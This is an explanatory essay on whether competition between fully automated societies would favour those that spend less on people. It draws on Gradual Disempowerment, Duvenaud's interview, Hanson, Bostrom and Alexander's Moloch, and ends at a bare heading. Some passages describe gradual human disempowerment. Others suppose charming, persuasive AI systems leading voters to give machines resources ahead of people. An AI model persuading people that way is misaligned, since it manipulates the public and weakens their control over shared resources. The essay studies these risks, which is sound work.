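# Competition between societies after human labour is automated: does it favour those that spend less on people?

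## What the question is, and why automation raises it

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether competition will favour societies that spend less on people once machines can do nearly all work. At present a country that neglects its people usually suffers for it, because those people staff its factories, pay its taxes and serve in its army. If machines did all this, a government could neglect its people without losing much output or weakening its defences much. It might even gain, because it could spend the savings on more machines or weapons. Some writers conclude that societies that keep providing generously for people would slowly lose ground to those that do not, much as natural selection weeds out organisms that waste energy. Others reply that the cost of providing for people would be too small to matter, that societies do not evolve in this way, or that institutions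 and political choice will settle the outcome.

If the argument is sound, it applies even when machines follow every instruction and nobody wishes people harm. A government devoted to its citizens could still find, year after year, that a rival with fewer people to support had more to spend on factories. The societies in question are mostly states, but the same reasoning covers any group that holds resources, decides who shares in them and has rivals, such as a settlement in space.

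### Full automation

Full automation is when machines can do almost all work more cheaply or better than people. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses nearly the same words to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level of AI that would bring this about. "Work" includes digging, nursing, soldiering and running a ministry as well as office work. The definition is about what machines can do, so a few people might still hold jobs, for instance because some worshippers insist on a human priest.

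Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over particular tasks and left people to move into others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do and why. Full automation would leave almost no other work to move into. Nobody would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same result, so the cost of machine work would cap wages, and the cap would fall as machines became cheaper.

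Wages need not fall steadily as labour is automated. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, quoted in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar simplified path, with wages growing at first and then collapsing before machines take over the last tasks. Rising wages in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence of where wages end up.

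In late 2026, AI is still well short of full automation, but it is improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents finished 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on ordinary tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the institute expects of an employee.

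### From investment to consumption

Economists call spending "investment" when it raises later output and "consumption" when people benefit from it directly. Much of what a modern society spends on its people is both. Schooling benefits pupils and makes them skilled workers. Medicine relieves patients and helps many of them return to work. Wages support households and buy the labour employers need.

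Suppose a year of schooling costs $10,000 and makes a pupil $1,000 a year more productive over a forty-year career. The society eventually gets $40,000 of extra output, so a rival that closed its schools to save the $10,000 would end up poorer. Now suppose machines can do anything the pupil might have learned to do, for less money. The schooling may do the pupil as much good as ever, but it no longer produces the extra $40,000, so a rival that closes its schools is $10,000 ahead for every pupil, every year.

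The same reversal applies to soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states built schools and extended political rights largely because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated troops. They note that payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, a rough indication of how much production still depends on people. Their history may overstate how far need, rather than conviction or popular pressure, drove governments. But the change of category does not depend on governments' motives, because even a government that opened schools out of benevolence got skilled workers for its money, and after full automation it would not.

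"Spending on people" means resources that a society uses to benefit humans and not for growth or defence. A vaccine that keeps a conscript fit for service is at least partly defence spending today. If machines replaced conscripts, the same vaccine would be entirely spending on people, even though the budget had not changed. Private spending counts too. If people lived on dividends from machines they owned, the money they spent on houses and holidays would be income that the society had not invested in new machines.

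A good deal of present spending is already close to pure consumption, so automation does not change its category. Hospices and public parks add little to output. Pensions also add little once the pensioner has stopped work, although the promise of a pension is part of what people work for. Rich countries pay these costs now and remain rich and well defended, which is some evidence that a society can afford a large amount of consumption and still keep up with its rivals. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because those rivals also need workers and have to pay many of the same costs.

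### Labour, values and the things valued

People's interests will not necessarily lose out just because people cannot compete as workers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why by separating three things: the labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. In his example, parents hire a guard to protect their children while they sleep. The guard provides the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what is valued. The children contribute nothing to their own protection and do not need to. If the parents replaced the guard with a better and cheaper machine, the children would be safer.

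In the present economy one person often fills all three roles. A baker bakes, decides what the earnings are for, and benefits from them. A baker whom nobody will hire might still keep the other two roles. Carlsmith accepts that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but he thinks machines could in principle do all the work under the direction of human values and for the good of human beings. He regards this picture as strange and too tidy, and real cases rarely separate the roles so neatly.

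The distinction rules out the argument about labour but leaves a better one about spending. The example extends to two households on a lawless street, with the same income and access to the same guards. One has children to feed and the other has none. Neither is at a disadvantage in labour, since both can hire the best guards available. But the childless household can spend its whole income on guards, and if it is also aggressive, its neighbours have reason to worry. How much they should worry depends on what share of income children cost, whether a house is easier to defend than to storm, and whether the households can agree to keep the peace. Much of the disagreement about automated societies is about the same three questions on a larger scale.

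### How a kind of society can lose

Selection between societies is the process by which some kinds of society become more common because they outgrow, conquer or outlast others, or because others copy them. The idea comes from biology, where natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential success. Individuals must differ, the differences must carry over from one generation to the next, and some of the differences must affect how many descendants an individual leaves. For societies, variation could mean that some spend generously on people and others do not. Inheritance would mean that a generous society tends to stay generous, and that any colonies or successor states it leaves tend to be generous too. Differential success would mean that the level of spending affects which societies grow, survive or attract imitators.

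Assadi's main historical example, the spread of farming, fits all three. Some Stone Age communities farmed and others foraged, and children mostly lived as their parents had. Farming produced more food from the same area of land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. The early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers, so it is unlikely that most people would have chosen this result if given the choice.

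A society that spends more on its people than its rivals do could lose in four ways.

- It could grow more slowly. Nobody attacks it, but its share of the world shrinks. If one economy grows at 3% a year and another of the same size at 4%, the faster one is about 2.6 times as large after a century.
- A rival could conquer it. This can happen quickly, and it requires only that the rival be stronger at the moment of attack and that defence be hard.
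- It could collapse from within, through bankruptcy, revolt or a coup, and leave its territory and resources to others. Collapse may count against the miserly society instead, at least for as long as hungry people are able to rebel.
- It could imitate its rivals. A government that sees a harsher neighbour pulling ahead may cut its own spending to keep up. No border moves and nobody dies in battle, yet there is one generous society fewer.

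Imitation is the hardest of these to identify, because governments also copy one another out of fashion or conviction, which is not a sign of competitive pressure. Copying counts as selection only when a government is responding to a rival's success or the fear of it. Whether modern societies meet the three conditions at all is disputed, and Assadi himself accepts that choice and mimicry now seem to shape the world more than selection does.

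### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on automation often switch, without saying so, between claiming that people will lose their jobs, that people will lose power, and that societies that provide for people will lose out to others. Any one of these claims could be true without the other two.

The loss of jobs follows almost directly from the definition of full automation, but it does not by itself leave people poor or powerless. Retired people do no paid work, yet many own property, vote and have governments that listen to them.

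The loss of power concerns who decides what the economy and the state are for. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form, "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the more severe form, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, for example because demand from machines has raised the price of land and energy. Neither form requires competition between societies, since a single world government could also strip its subjects of all influence.

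The claim that societies which provide for people will lose out is about relations between societies, so it could hold even where people fully control their own society. Citizens might vote for good schools and long holidays, get them, and then be conquered by a neighbour that spent its money on weapons instead. Strengthening democracy at home would not help them much, but a treaty or a strong defence might.

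The claims are related. Once people lose their jobs, spending on them no longer pays for itself, and once they lose power, there may be nobody left to insist on it. But an argument for one claim is easily mistaken for an argument for another. When Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be "displaced by those who do not", they mean pressure to remove people from work and from decisions. A society could give in to that pressure entirely, hand every job to machines, and still spend lavishly on its people. A separate argument is needed to show that this spending would also put the society at a competitive disadvantage.

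### Four positions

Four broad answers are in circulation, and some writers hold parts of more than one.

- Competition will punish societies that keep spending on people, because their rivals can put the same resources into growth and arms; Kulveit and colleagues supply much of the reasoning for this view.
- Unchecked competition will also change what societies value, until the world has moved in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi calls an "evolutionary future".
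- Competition can leave room for people, because a society that cares about them can copy any rival's method of gaining resources (the AI researcher Paul Christiano named this the "strategy-stealing assumption") and because keeping people well may cost only a small part of a vast automated income.
- Institutions and political choice decide the outcome, as Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue when they credit markets under democratic government with steering industrial societies past the crisis that Marx predicted, and expect the same institutions, suitably adapted, to work again.

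## The view that competition will punish societies that keep spending on people

The case that competition will punish generous societies starts from a claim about why societies became generous. It has four steps.

1. Governments educated their people, let them prosper and gave them the vote because doing so raised output and won wars.
2. Full automation removes that reason.
3. A government that then moves resources from people to machines gains on its rivals.
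4. The rivals have to do the same or decline.

Historians and political scientists have argued over governments' motives for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on the opening claim. The claim that a government that spends less on its people would gain on one that spends more is mostly a prediction.

### Why governments came to need their people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Western governments have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. His example, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is Prussia. Armies of musketeers were beating the older mixture of knights and badly armed peasants, and a musket army needed many men with some education. So Prussia began to school its people in the 1700s. The elite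 disliked the prospect of more capable subjects but accepted it because the alternative was a weaker army. The chronology is loose, since knights had stopped deciding battles long before the eighteenth century, but the story shows how military competition can push a ruler into a policy that benefits people, even if that isn't the ruler's aim.

Dafoe also wrote *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel. "Anarchy" is the usual term in international relations for the absence of any authority above states. Their thesis, as Kulveit and colleagues report it, is that pressure from rivals strongly influences how far a state supports human flourishing. Under competition, in the article's words, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". One ruler may prefer obedient and ignorant subjects and another free and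 educated ones, but if one arrangement wins wars and the other loses them, the rulers' preferences matter little in the long run.

This mechanism can work for people or against them, depending on the technology. MacInnes and his co-authors warn that an invention which looks beneficial may lower human well-being if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive. Similarly, *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a new technology to a change in the biological environment, after which a trait that used to hold a state back may become an advantage, and the reverse. On this view, mass schooling helps a state compete only under certain technological conditions.

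In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, which political scientists usually treat as separate questions. He counts the need for large armies and for educated workers among the reasons they arose. But he notes that the benefits of education took decades to arrive and spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little to gain by paying for it. That rather helps the argument from competition between states, because a state could wait for the gains and tax them wherever they appeared.

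To explain why democracies lasted, von Knebel cites a finding that income per head rises by about 20% after a country democratises, and notes that democracies have won an unusually large share of their wars. The evidence on innovation is less clear. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no such link. Democracies may also win more often because their leaders, who can lose office over a failed war, choose their wars more carefully. If so, some of the democratic advantage comes from open debate and accountable leaders and has little to do with labour. Full automation might not remove that advantage, although von Knebel expects AI to help autocrats gather information and make decisions, where they have traditionally been weak.

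### What governments would stop needing

Even the harshest governments have depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a totalitarian state needs human guards and informers, and that ordinary states rely on most citizens to pay taxes and obey laws without being forced. They then consider how three kinds of dependence would change if machines replaced people.

Taxes would come mainly from the profits of automated firms, so a government would lose its financial interest in a skilled and productive population. Once the police and army were automated, they would no longer restrain the government. At present a government cannot treat its soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did, and individual soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Machines have no families to protect, and they could also detect and break up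 protests before they grew. Machines might also come to draft laws and decide court cases, until few people could understand the rules they lived under or challenge an official's decision.

Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours two everyday examples from Canada. He believes that public health officials there would have kept people at home for longer during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the government reopened partly because it needed people to run the economy. He also mentioned that the province of New Brunswick banned private walks in the woods during a season of forest fires but let industrial activity there continue. Neither example isolates the effect of needing workers, since voters were also tired of lockdowns. Still, they show how that need can protect freedoms that nobody defends for their own sake.

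The withdrawal of investment in people could begin before machines are ready to replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects machines to take over radiology in ten years has little reason to spend a decade on medical training, and a hospital has little reason to pay for it. The resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary, which encourages further investment in machines. Regulation may also encourage automation, because employers must observe minimum wages and safety rules and pay social contributions for human workers, but face few comparable costs for AI.

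Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave this loss of incentive its best-known name in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They adapted it from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to neglect their citizens. A ruler who lives on oil revenue gains little from building schools, and they argue that a government or company living on the output of machines would gain as little. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison with the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from resources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. The curse would affect even a country with no rivals.

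But losing an economic reason to spend on people doesn't give a government a reason to stop. If schools no longer pay for themselves, a government that cares about its citizens can keep funding schools, as it funds parks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, put a cautious version of the argument to him, that a country that gave its people no education or rights might end up just as powerful as one that did. Duvenaud went further and said that countries that let people take a meaningful part would probably be at a disadvantage, which is the stronger claim that the argument from competition needs.

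### Why a generous society might fall behind

Some of the disadvantage that writers predict comes from keeping people at work or in charge. According to Kulveit and colleagues, countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that hand more of this work to AI. They think the same could happen to a country that gives up some of the economic benefits of AI to keep its people in control. If only some countries did this, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least power. Speed is much of the reason, since an army of machines is slower when a human officer must approve every shot. But a country could automate everything and still spend the proceeds on its people. Any disadvantage it faced would have to come from the spending itself or from what people did with their political rights.

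Duvenaud expects little pressure on the spending itself at first. He told 80,000 Hours that goods and services would become cheap, the machine economy would keep growing, and people would live quietly in luxury apartments that nobody had much reason to take from them. The pressure would come after the economy had doubled many times and something basic, perhaps land or power, ran short. An acre occupied by a few families could then support perhaps millions of artificial minds instead, and others would begin to regard the families as "criminally decadent". Duvenaud compares this to present-day property taxes, which some people favour because they push elderly owners out of houses too big for them.

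Wiblin objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources of space, so leaving people their share would use almost none of the total. Duvenaud replied with an analogy to monkeys in a forest next to a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the forest. But if the city spreads plot by plot, whoever lives at the forest's edge gains by clearing the next few trees, however little those trees matter to the city as a whole. This is a good reply to the idea that people's share is safe because it is small. However, the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce a boundary, since a guarded fence would protect the forest from the same neighbours.

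Duvenaud's argument about political rights begins with people who have no work and live on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They could improve their position only by persuading the government to pay their group more. He told 80,000 Hours that many would become full-time activists, and that policy would swing with whichever campaign was winning that week. A state can tolerate roadblocks and strikes while most people have jobs to go to, but he thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, it would have to suppress protest or collapse. A government that crushed dissent early would then be more stable, and presumably stronger, than one that allowed it.

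Duvenaud also expects these disputes to be more bitter than most disputes today, because people who depend on a fixed budget can gain only at one another's expense, while people who earn their own living seldom hurt a neighbour by succeeding. He compares the dependants to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He concedes that they might cooperate to enlarge the budget, and he stresses that he wants to protect liberal societies and would hate to talk people out of them.

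Retired people give some reason to doubt that idle citizens would wreck a state. In many countries they already live largely on public payments and have plenty of free time, and they have not made those countries ungovernable. Wiblin questioned whether rivalry between states would be fierce enough to outweigh a population's interest in defending its own rights. Even if Duvenaud is right about the turmoil, a government could ban protest and keep the payments, since well-fed people are less likely to revolt. Duvenaud's argument therefore supports the prediction that people will lose power more strongly than the prediction that societies will stop spending on them.

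### A race that every participant can see

The last step in the argument is that once some societies have moved resources from people to machines, others must follow. Seeing where this leads may not be enough to stop them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that see exactly where they are heading and carry on, although the model does not cover states and the harm in it comes from lost customers.

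The model has N identical firms. Each decides what fraction of its tasks to give to AI, and each automated task eliminates one worker's job. The firm saves s on each automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also pays an integration cost that rises at a rate k as it automates more, because it automates the easiest tasks first. Laid-off workers spend less. If workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, and other jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of a lost wage w, then each layoff reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

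That loss falls equally on all the firms, so the firm that made the layoff bears only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its share of the loss plus the integration cost, which happens when it has automated a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so perfect foresight about them does not help.

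To illustrate, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose that AI costs 30% of the wage, that workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and that 30% of lost income is replaced. With a wage of 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. If k is also 1, so that the hardest task costs a full wage to integrate, the equations give the following results.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Gain in profit per job, as a share of the wage |
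|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for the firms as a group and makes the same profit as if none had automated. Workers lose about half their wage income. This is negative-sum competition, in which every participant ends up worse off than they would be under an agreement open to them. If the integration cost falls to zero, every firm replaces its whole workforce, even where they would all have made more profit by automating less.

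Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI widens the gap. Each firm expects it to win customers from rivals, but the rivals use it too and the gains cancel out. A voluntary agreement doesn't hold, because every firm does better by breaking it. A universal basic income raises living standards but doesn't change any firm's reason to automate. They find only one remedy sufficient, a tax on each automated task equal to the losses it causes other firms.

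Two hostile states could be in a similar position if one cuts pensions to buy drones and the other does the same, leaving neither safer and both populations poorer. But the model does not show that states are in that position. Its firms hurt one another because they share customers, whereas a state need not depend on spending by its enemy's population. If benefits fully replaced lost wages, ℓ would be zero and the firms' problem would disappear, but there is no obvious equivalent remedy for states. The outlook for states is also worse in some respects. They have no government above them to collect the tax, and a state that holds back might be conquered, while a firm in the model that holds back only loses some profit.

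Researchers disagree about how much rivalry limits states' welfare spending. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that at a conference he helped to organise, a political scientist who had worked with Dafoe described how rivalry limits what states can spend on welfare, much as an arms race takes money from the poor. Someone else had applied to the conference with a game-theoretic model, offered as a direct reply to MacInnes and his co-authors, in which two powers settle into a stable balance and both still spend heavily on welfare. So competition does not force spending down in every model, and the number of rivals may matter for states as it does for firms.

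### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society under this kind of pressure can rely less than it might expect on its institutions to hold each other in check, because the economy, culture and the state could all stop serving people at about the same time. Such checks include voters making the government tax automated firms and public opinion shaming the firms that behave worst.

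Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the harm a bad idea could do, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines also wrote, chose and passed on ideas, a creed could spread even while its followers suffered. In their milder outcome, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare it to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence on the societies around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand most of the culture around them, and might serve mainly as recruits in disputes between machines.

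The state also has a milder and a harsher version. In the milder version, elections continue and public services may be excellent, but politicians ask machines which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean. Citizens vote on decisions that nobody in office fully controls. In the harsher version, the state pursues its own survival and treats its people as a nuisance or a security risk.

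Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why trouble in one area would spread.

- Influence works equally well for good and bad purposes. Tobacco companies used their wealth to sway both governments and public attitudes for decades, and automated firms could do the same on a larger scale.
- A remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If the government replaces lost wages with payments, people who used to finance the state now depend on it, and they lose a hold over it just when they need one.
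- The same temptations exist everywhere. Companies want lighter regulation, states want an advantage over other states, and lonely people want machine companions, so nobody has to plan the overall result.

The point about remedies matters most for spending on people, because public payments are the usual answer to mass unemployment. It does not necessarily rule them out, since payments under a strong constitution are harder to withdraw than payments made at a ruler's discretion. Duvenaud cites Norway as a country whose democratic government committed itself to sharing its oil wealth. He thinks private ownership is also more fragile than people assume. English landowners held most of the wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they missed most of the new fortunes. He admitted to 80,000 Hours that he had no decisive account of how human owners would lose even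 a small, permanent income from the machine economy, but he finds it alarming to own something that one neither runs nor understands.

Evidence that culture could turn against spending on people is thin so far. Duvenaud's example is from when OpenAI released GPT-5 and tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o. Many users had formed close attachments to GPT-4o, and they protested until the company backed down. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that nobody was disempowered, since these users got what they wanted, but the case interests him because people campaigned to give resources to a machine. If later systems are far more charming and persuasive, many voters may come to think that some machines deserve resources more than some people do. A democratic government might then cut its spending on people with its voters' approval, without any pressure from a rival.

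### Whether comparative advantage would keep people employed

Economists have a standard objection to the idea that machines will leave people without work, based on the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, people should still specialise in the tasks where they are least far behind, because there are gains from trade. If this keeps people productive, spending on them continues to pay for itself, and the argument that competition will punish that spending fails.

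Suppose a machine can produce either 100 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can produce either 1 design or 10 meals. The machine is better at both, but it makes one fewer design for each meal it cooks, while the person can cook 10 meals by giving up only 1 design. If the machine's owner trades 5 designs for 10 of the person's meals, the machine can make 10 designs in the time it would have spent cooking, which leaves the owner 5 designs ahead. The person gets 5 designs for an hour of cooking, instead of the 1 they could have made in that time.

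The arithmetic is correct, but the cost of machine work still caps the person's wage. The machine could have cooked the same 10 meals in a tenth of an hour, so if its time costs a dollar an hour, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. Wiblin made the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview, suggesting that machines might eventually do everything people can for less than it costs to feed a person. He thinks the economists' objection is a good reason to expect a long delay, because machines may have to be well above human level before people cannot find any jobs.

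Duvenaud replied that people might not be worth employing even at very low wages. Companies would not want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, because supervising them and correcting their mistakes would cost more than their work was worth. Adults might be in the same position in an economy built around machines. A human in a fast automated office would slow the machines down and introduce errors they had to fix, so the person's work could be worth less than nothing. Duvenaud also expects attitudes to change, until letting a human surgeon operate seems as reckless as handing the scalpel to a child visiting a parent's workplace.

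These replies work well once automation is nearly complete, which is the argument's premise, but less well for the years before, when machines are still scarce enough that their owners would rather use them for something else. If people could still earn good wages at that stage, a government would have the money and an ordinary economic reason to keep investing in them, and time to prepare for near-complete automation.

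### Whether good advice would prevent it

Another objection is that people will lose their jobs but probably won't let the rest happen. If AI systems serve their users, they should be able to predict these dangers and tell people how to vote and what to demand. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this was the biggest reason for hope, but he gave two reasons why it might not be enough.

Knowing about a danger does not always make it possible to stop it. Duvenaud's examples are world wars, which efforts at prevention can help cause, and companies, which become more bureaucratic as they age even though everyone involved has seen it happen before. The First World War is an uncertain case, because some of the leaders who entered it badly misjudged how long and destructive it would be, and better advice might have helped them. The firms in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are a clearer case,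 because they know everything about the losses ahead and still automate, and an honest adviser would tell any one of them to do so.

The other reason is that powerful people may not let everyone else have good AI advisers. Almost everybody agrees that an AI should refuse to help build a bomb, but it is less clear whether it should help citizens organise a very effective protest or bring down a government that deserves it. Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow such help for long. He expects them to keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave the public with restricted versions. If he is right, citizens would get the worst advice on opposing their government, which is where they would need it most.

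Good advisers could help people reach agreements as well as warn them. Wiblin suggested that rival powers might jointly build an AI that all of them could inspect and that would enforce a division of resources, even after one of them had become much stronger than the rest. Duvenaud agreed that the ability to coordinate will probably increase, but said it is not at all clear whether this or the pressure of competition will prevail in the long run. He worries about the timing, because people have a great deal of influence now, while they are poor at coordinating, and he expects that influence to decline as coordination becomes easier.

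## The view that unchecked competition will also change what societies value

Competing societies that all want to spend more on people might one day agree to let one another do so, but some writers think that competition will remove the desire to spend more as well as the ability. If societies that care about their people keep losing to societies that care mainly about growth, the growth-focused societies will eventually hold most of the world's resources, and they will spend little on people because they see no reason to spend more.

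Competition could change which values prevail without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that societies devoted to growth start with 10% of the world economy and grow at 4% a year, while all the others grow at 3%. After 500 years at those rates, the societies devoted to growth would have about 93% of the world economy. People may also change their minds. A government that cuts pensions to buy weapons will probably tell voters that the pensions were wasteful, and the next generation of ministers may believe it.

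### Settlers at the frontier of space

An early mathematical version of the argument is about space travel. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that found new colonies further out. He asked how the settlers at the front of the wave would behave if they could choose their own strategies and nobody could reserve an empty star in advance.

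A colony gathers resources R, which increase the longer it waits. It uses a fixed amount F on launching equipment and a further C on each seed, so it can launch (R − F)/C seeds. If only one seed in A survives the journey, the colony founds on average G = (R − F)/(C × A) new colonies.

Hanson shows that G, the average number of surviving colonies each colony founds, must settle at 1 at the very front. If leading colonies each founded two others, they could leave earlier, or fly faster and lose more ships, and still replace themselves. Those that did would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until the front-line colonies have no surplus left to trade for speed. Each then launches a great many seeds, of which one survives on average.

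Hanson's model has no term for spending on inhabitants, but one is easy to add. Front-line colonies have nothing to spare, so even a little spending on comfort would eventually remove a lineage from the front. Ignoring the fixed cost, a colony that spent a tenth of its resources on its inhabitants' comfort would launch a tenth fewer seeds and found 0.9 colonies instead of 1. If its descendants did the same and tried to keep pace, they would have 12% as many colonies after twenty generations as a lineage that spent nothing on comfort, and about 0.003% as many after a hundred.

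The result requires that settlers' values vary or be able to change, that colonies be free to act on them, and that the process run for a very long time. Hanson also assumes that the first seed to reach a star keeps it, so a slow colony misses out on new territory but doesn't lose its home. This makes his settlers safer than most states have been. He finds that large resources could lie unused far behind the front, although he expects the few settlers left there to be in a hurry to catch up. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that comfort-loving societies would become a small share of the total than to the claim that they would be destroyed.

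States on Earth have almost no empty land to race for, but Hanson suggests that companies "colonise" new products and designs in a similar way. In a later essay on space settlement, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants might strip their surroundings as fast as possible or live sustainably, and that the mix of the two would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

### Why the present may be an exception

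Rich countries today do many things that bring no competitive advantage, and they are thriving. Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that they can do this because people now live in a brief period when wealth protects them from the consequences of their choices. Income has grown faster than population for a couple of centuries, so a family or a nation can act on beliefs that would have ruined its ancestors.

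He argues that this cannot last. If income merely doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms from which to produce it. Income growth must therefore slow almost to nothing. Population growth need not slow too, because some groups, such as the Hutterites, have many more children than their neighbours. Unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy and bring income per head down to near subsistence. Values that help the people who hold them survive and reproduce would then matter again.

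Several of the habits that Hanson expects our descendants to find bizarre are forms of spending on people, such as medicine that does not improve health and education that does not make pupils more productive. After full automation, nearly all education would fit that description. Hanson also includes democracy among these habits, because he thinks it gives too much weight to the passing opinions of the median voter.

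A reader commenting on *This is the Dream Time* replied that it is odd to assume everyone will be free to have children, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes problems. This is a serious objection to the prediction of poverty, and Hanson himself makes an exception for strong central controls. The objection matters less for competing automated societies, where factories or AI systems may multiply instead of people. A government could hold its human population steady and still be under pressure to put every spare resource into machines.

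Assadi gives another reason to think the present is unusual. Technology now changes so fast that the conditions favouring any set of institutions disappear before it has time to outcompete the rest and spread. If technology eventually stops changing, societies could compete under the same conditions for thousands of years, giving small disadvantages time to add up.

### Work without enjoyment

Hanson expected our hard-pressed descendants to be "basically happy", but the philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described two futures in which intelligent life keeps becoming more complex and productive but loses everything that makes it worth having.

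In one future, people exist as software and can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. Each handover saves money, so those who hand over more do better. Eventually there may be a great deal of efficient information processing but nobody left who is conscious. In the other future, the minds remain conscious but have given up play, humour, art and love. Bostrom suggests that people evolved some of these pleasures partly to show off their health and talents. If an inspector could measure a worker's abilities directly, the worker would have no competitive reason to write poems.

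Bostrom's paper extends the argument about how much a society spends to the kinds of beings it contains. Assadi describes a similar process in which digital minds, which are easy to copy and modify, evolve to be better at their jobs. They might concentrate harder or enjoy their work more, but they might equally become more afraid of doing it badly. Digital minds could also lose old goals that are no longer useful, as whales lost their feet.

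Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed what competition rewards, for example by taxing beings that gave up everything valuable and supporting those that did not. The policy would have to start before the beings it was meant to tax became too powerful to tax.

### Moloch

The argument reached a much wider audience through Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog essay named after an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander describes competitions in which anyone can get ahead by giving up something they value. The rest then have to do the same or fail, and eventually everyone is back in the same relative position without the thing they gave up. A reader's summary, *Notes on Moloch*, lists his ten examples, including arms races, cancer, the adoption of farming, and governments that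 cut taxes to attract business.

Alexander's contribution is partly to show how many different situations have this structure. He also asks why the world isn't already much worse, and names four things that hold such competitions back:

- There may be resources to spare, so that competitors can afford some waste.
- Physical limits may protect people. Even a brutal slave-owner has to let his slaves eat and sleep.
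- Competitors may have to please someone, as firms have to please customers and politicians have to please voters.
- The competitors may coordinate, through a government or otherwise.

He does not expect any check on competition except coordination to survive sufficiently advanced technology. Full automation would weaken the physical limits, for example, because an owner of machines has no workers who need food and sleep. Firms would still have to please their customers, but those customers might increasingly be other automated firms.

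Alexander concludes that a single well-ordered society that tried to shut itself off from competitive pressures would probably be unable to compete with foreigners who accepted no such limits. He hopes instead for what he calls a Gardener, an entity devoted to human values and powerful enough to restrain competition everywhere.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that the outlook improves a great deal if people are only 95% selfish. This is plausible for many of his examples, because a few people willing to punish cheats, even when doing so leaves them worse off, can keep a whole community honest. But if competition also changes values, there may be fewer such people in each generation unless the community finds some way to reward them.

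### What counts as an evolutionary future

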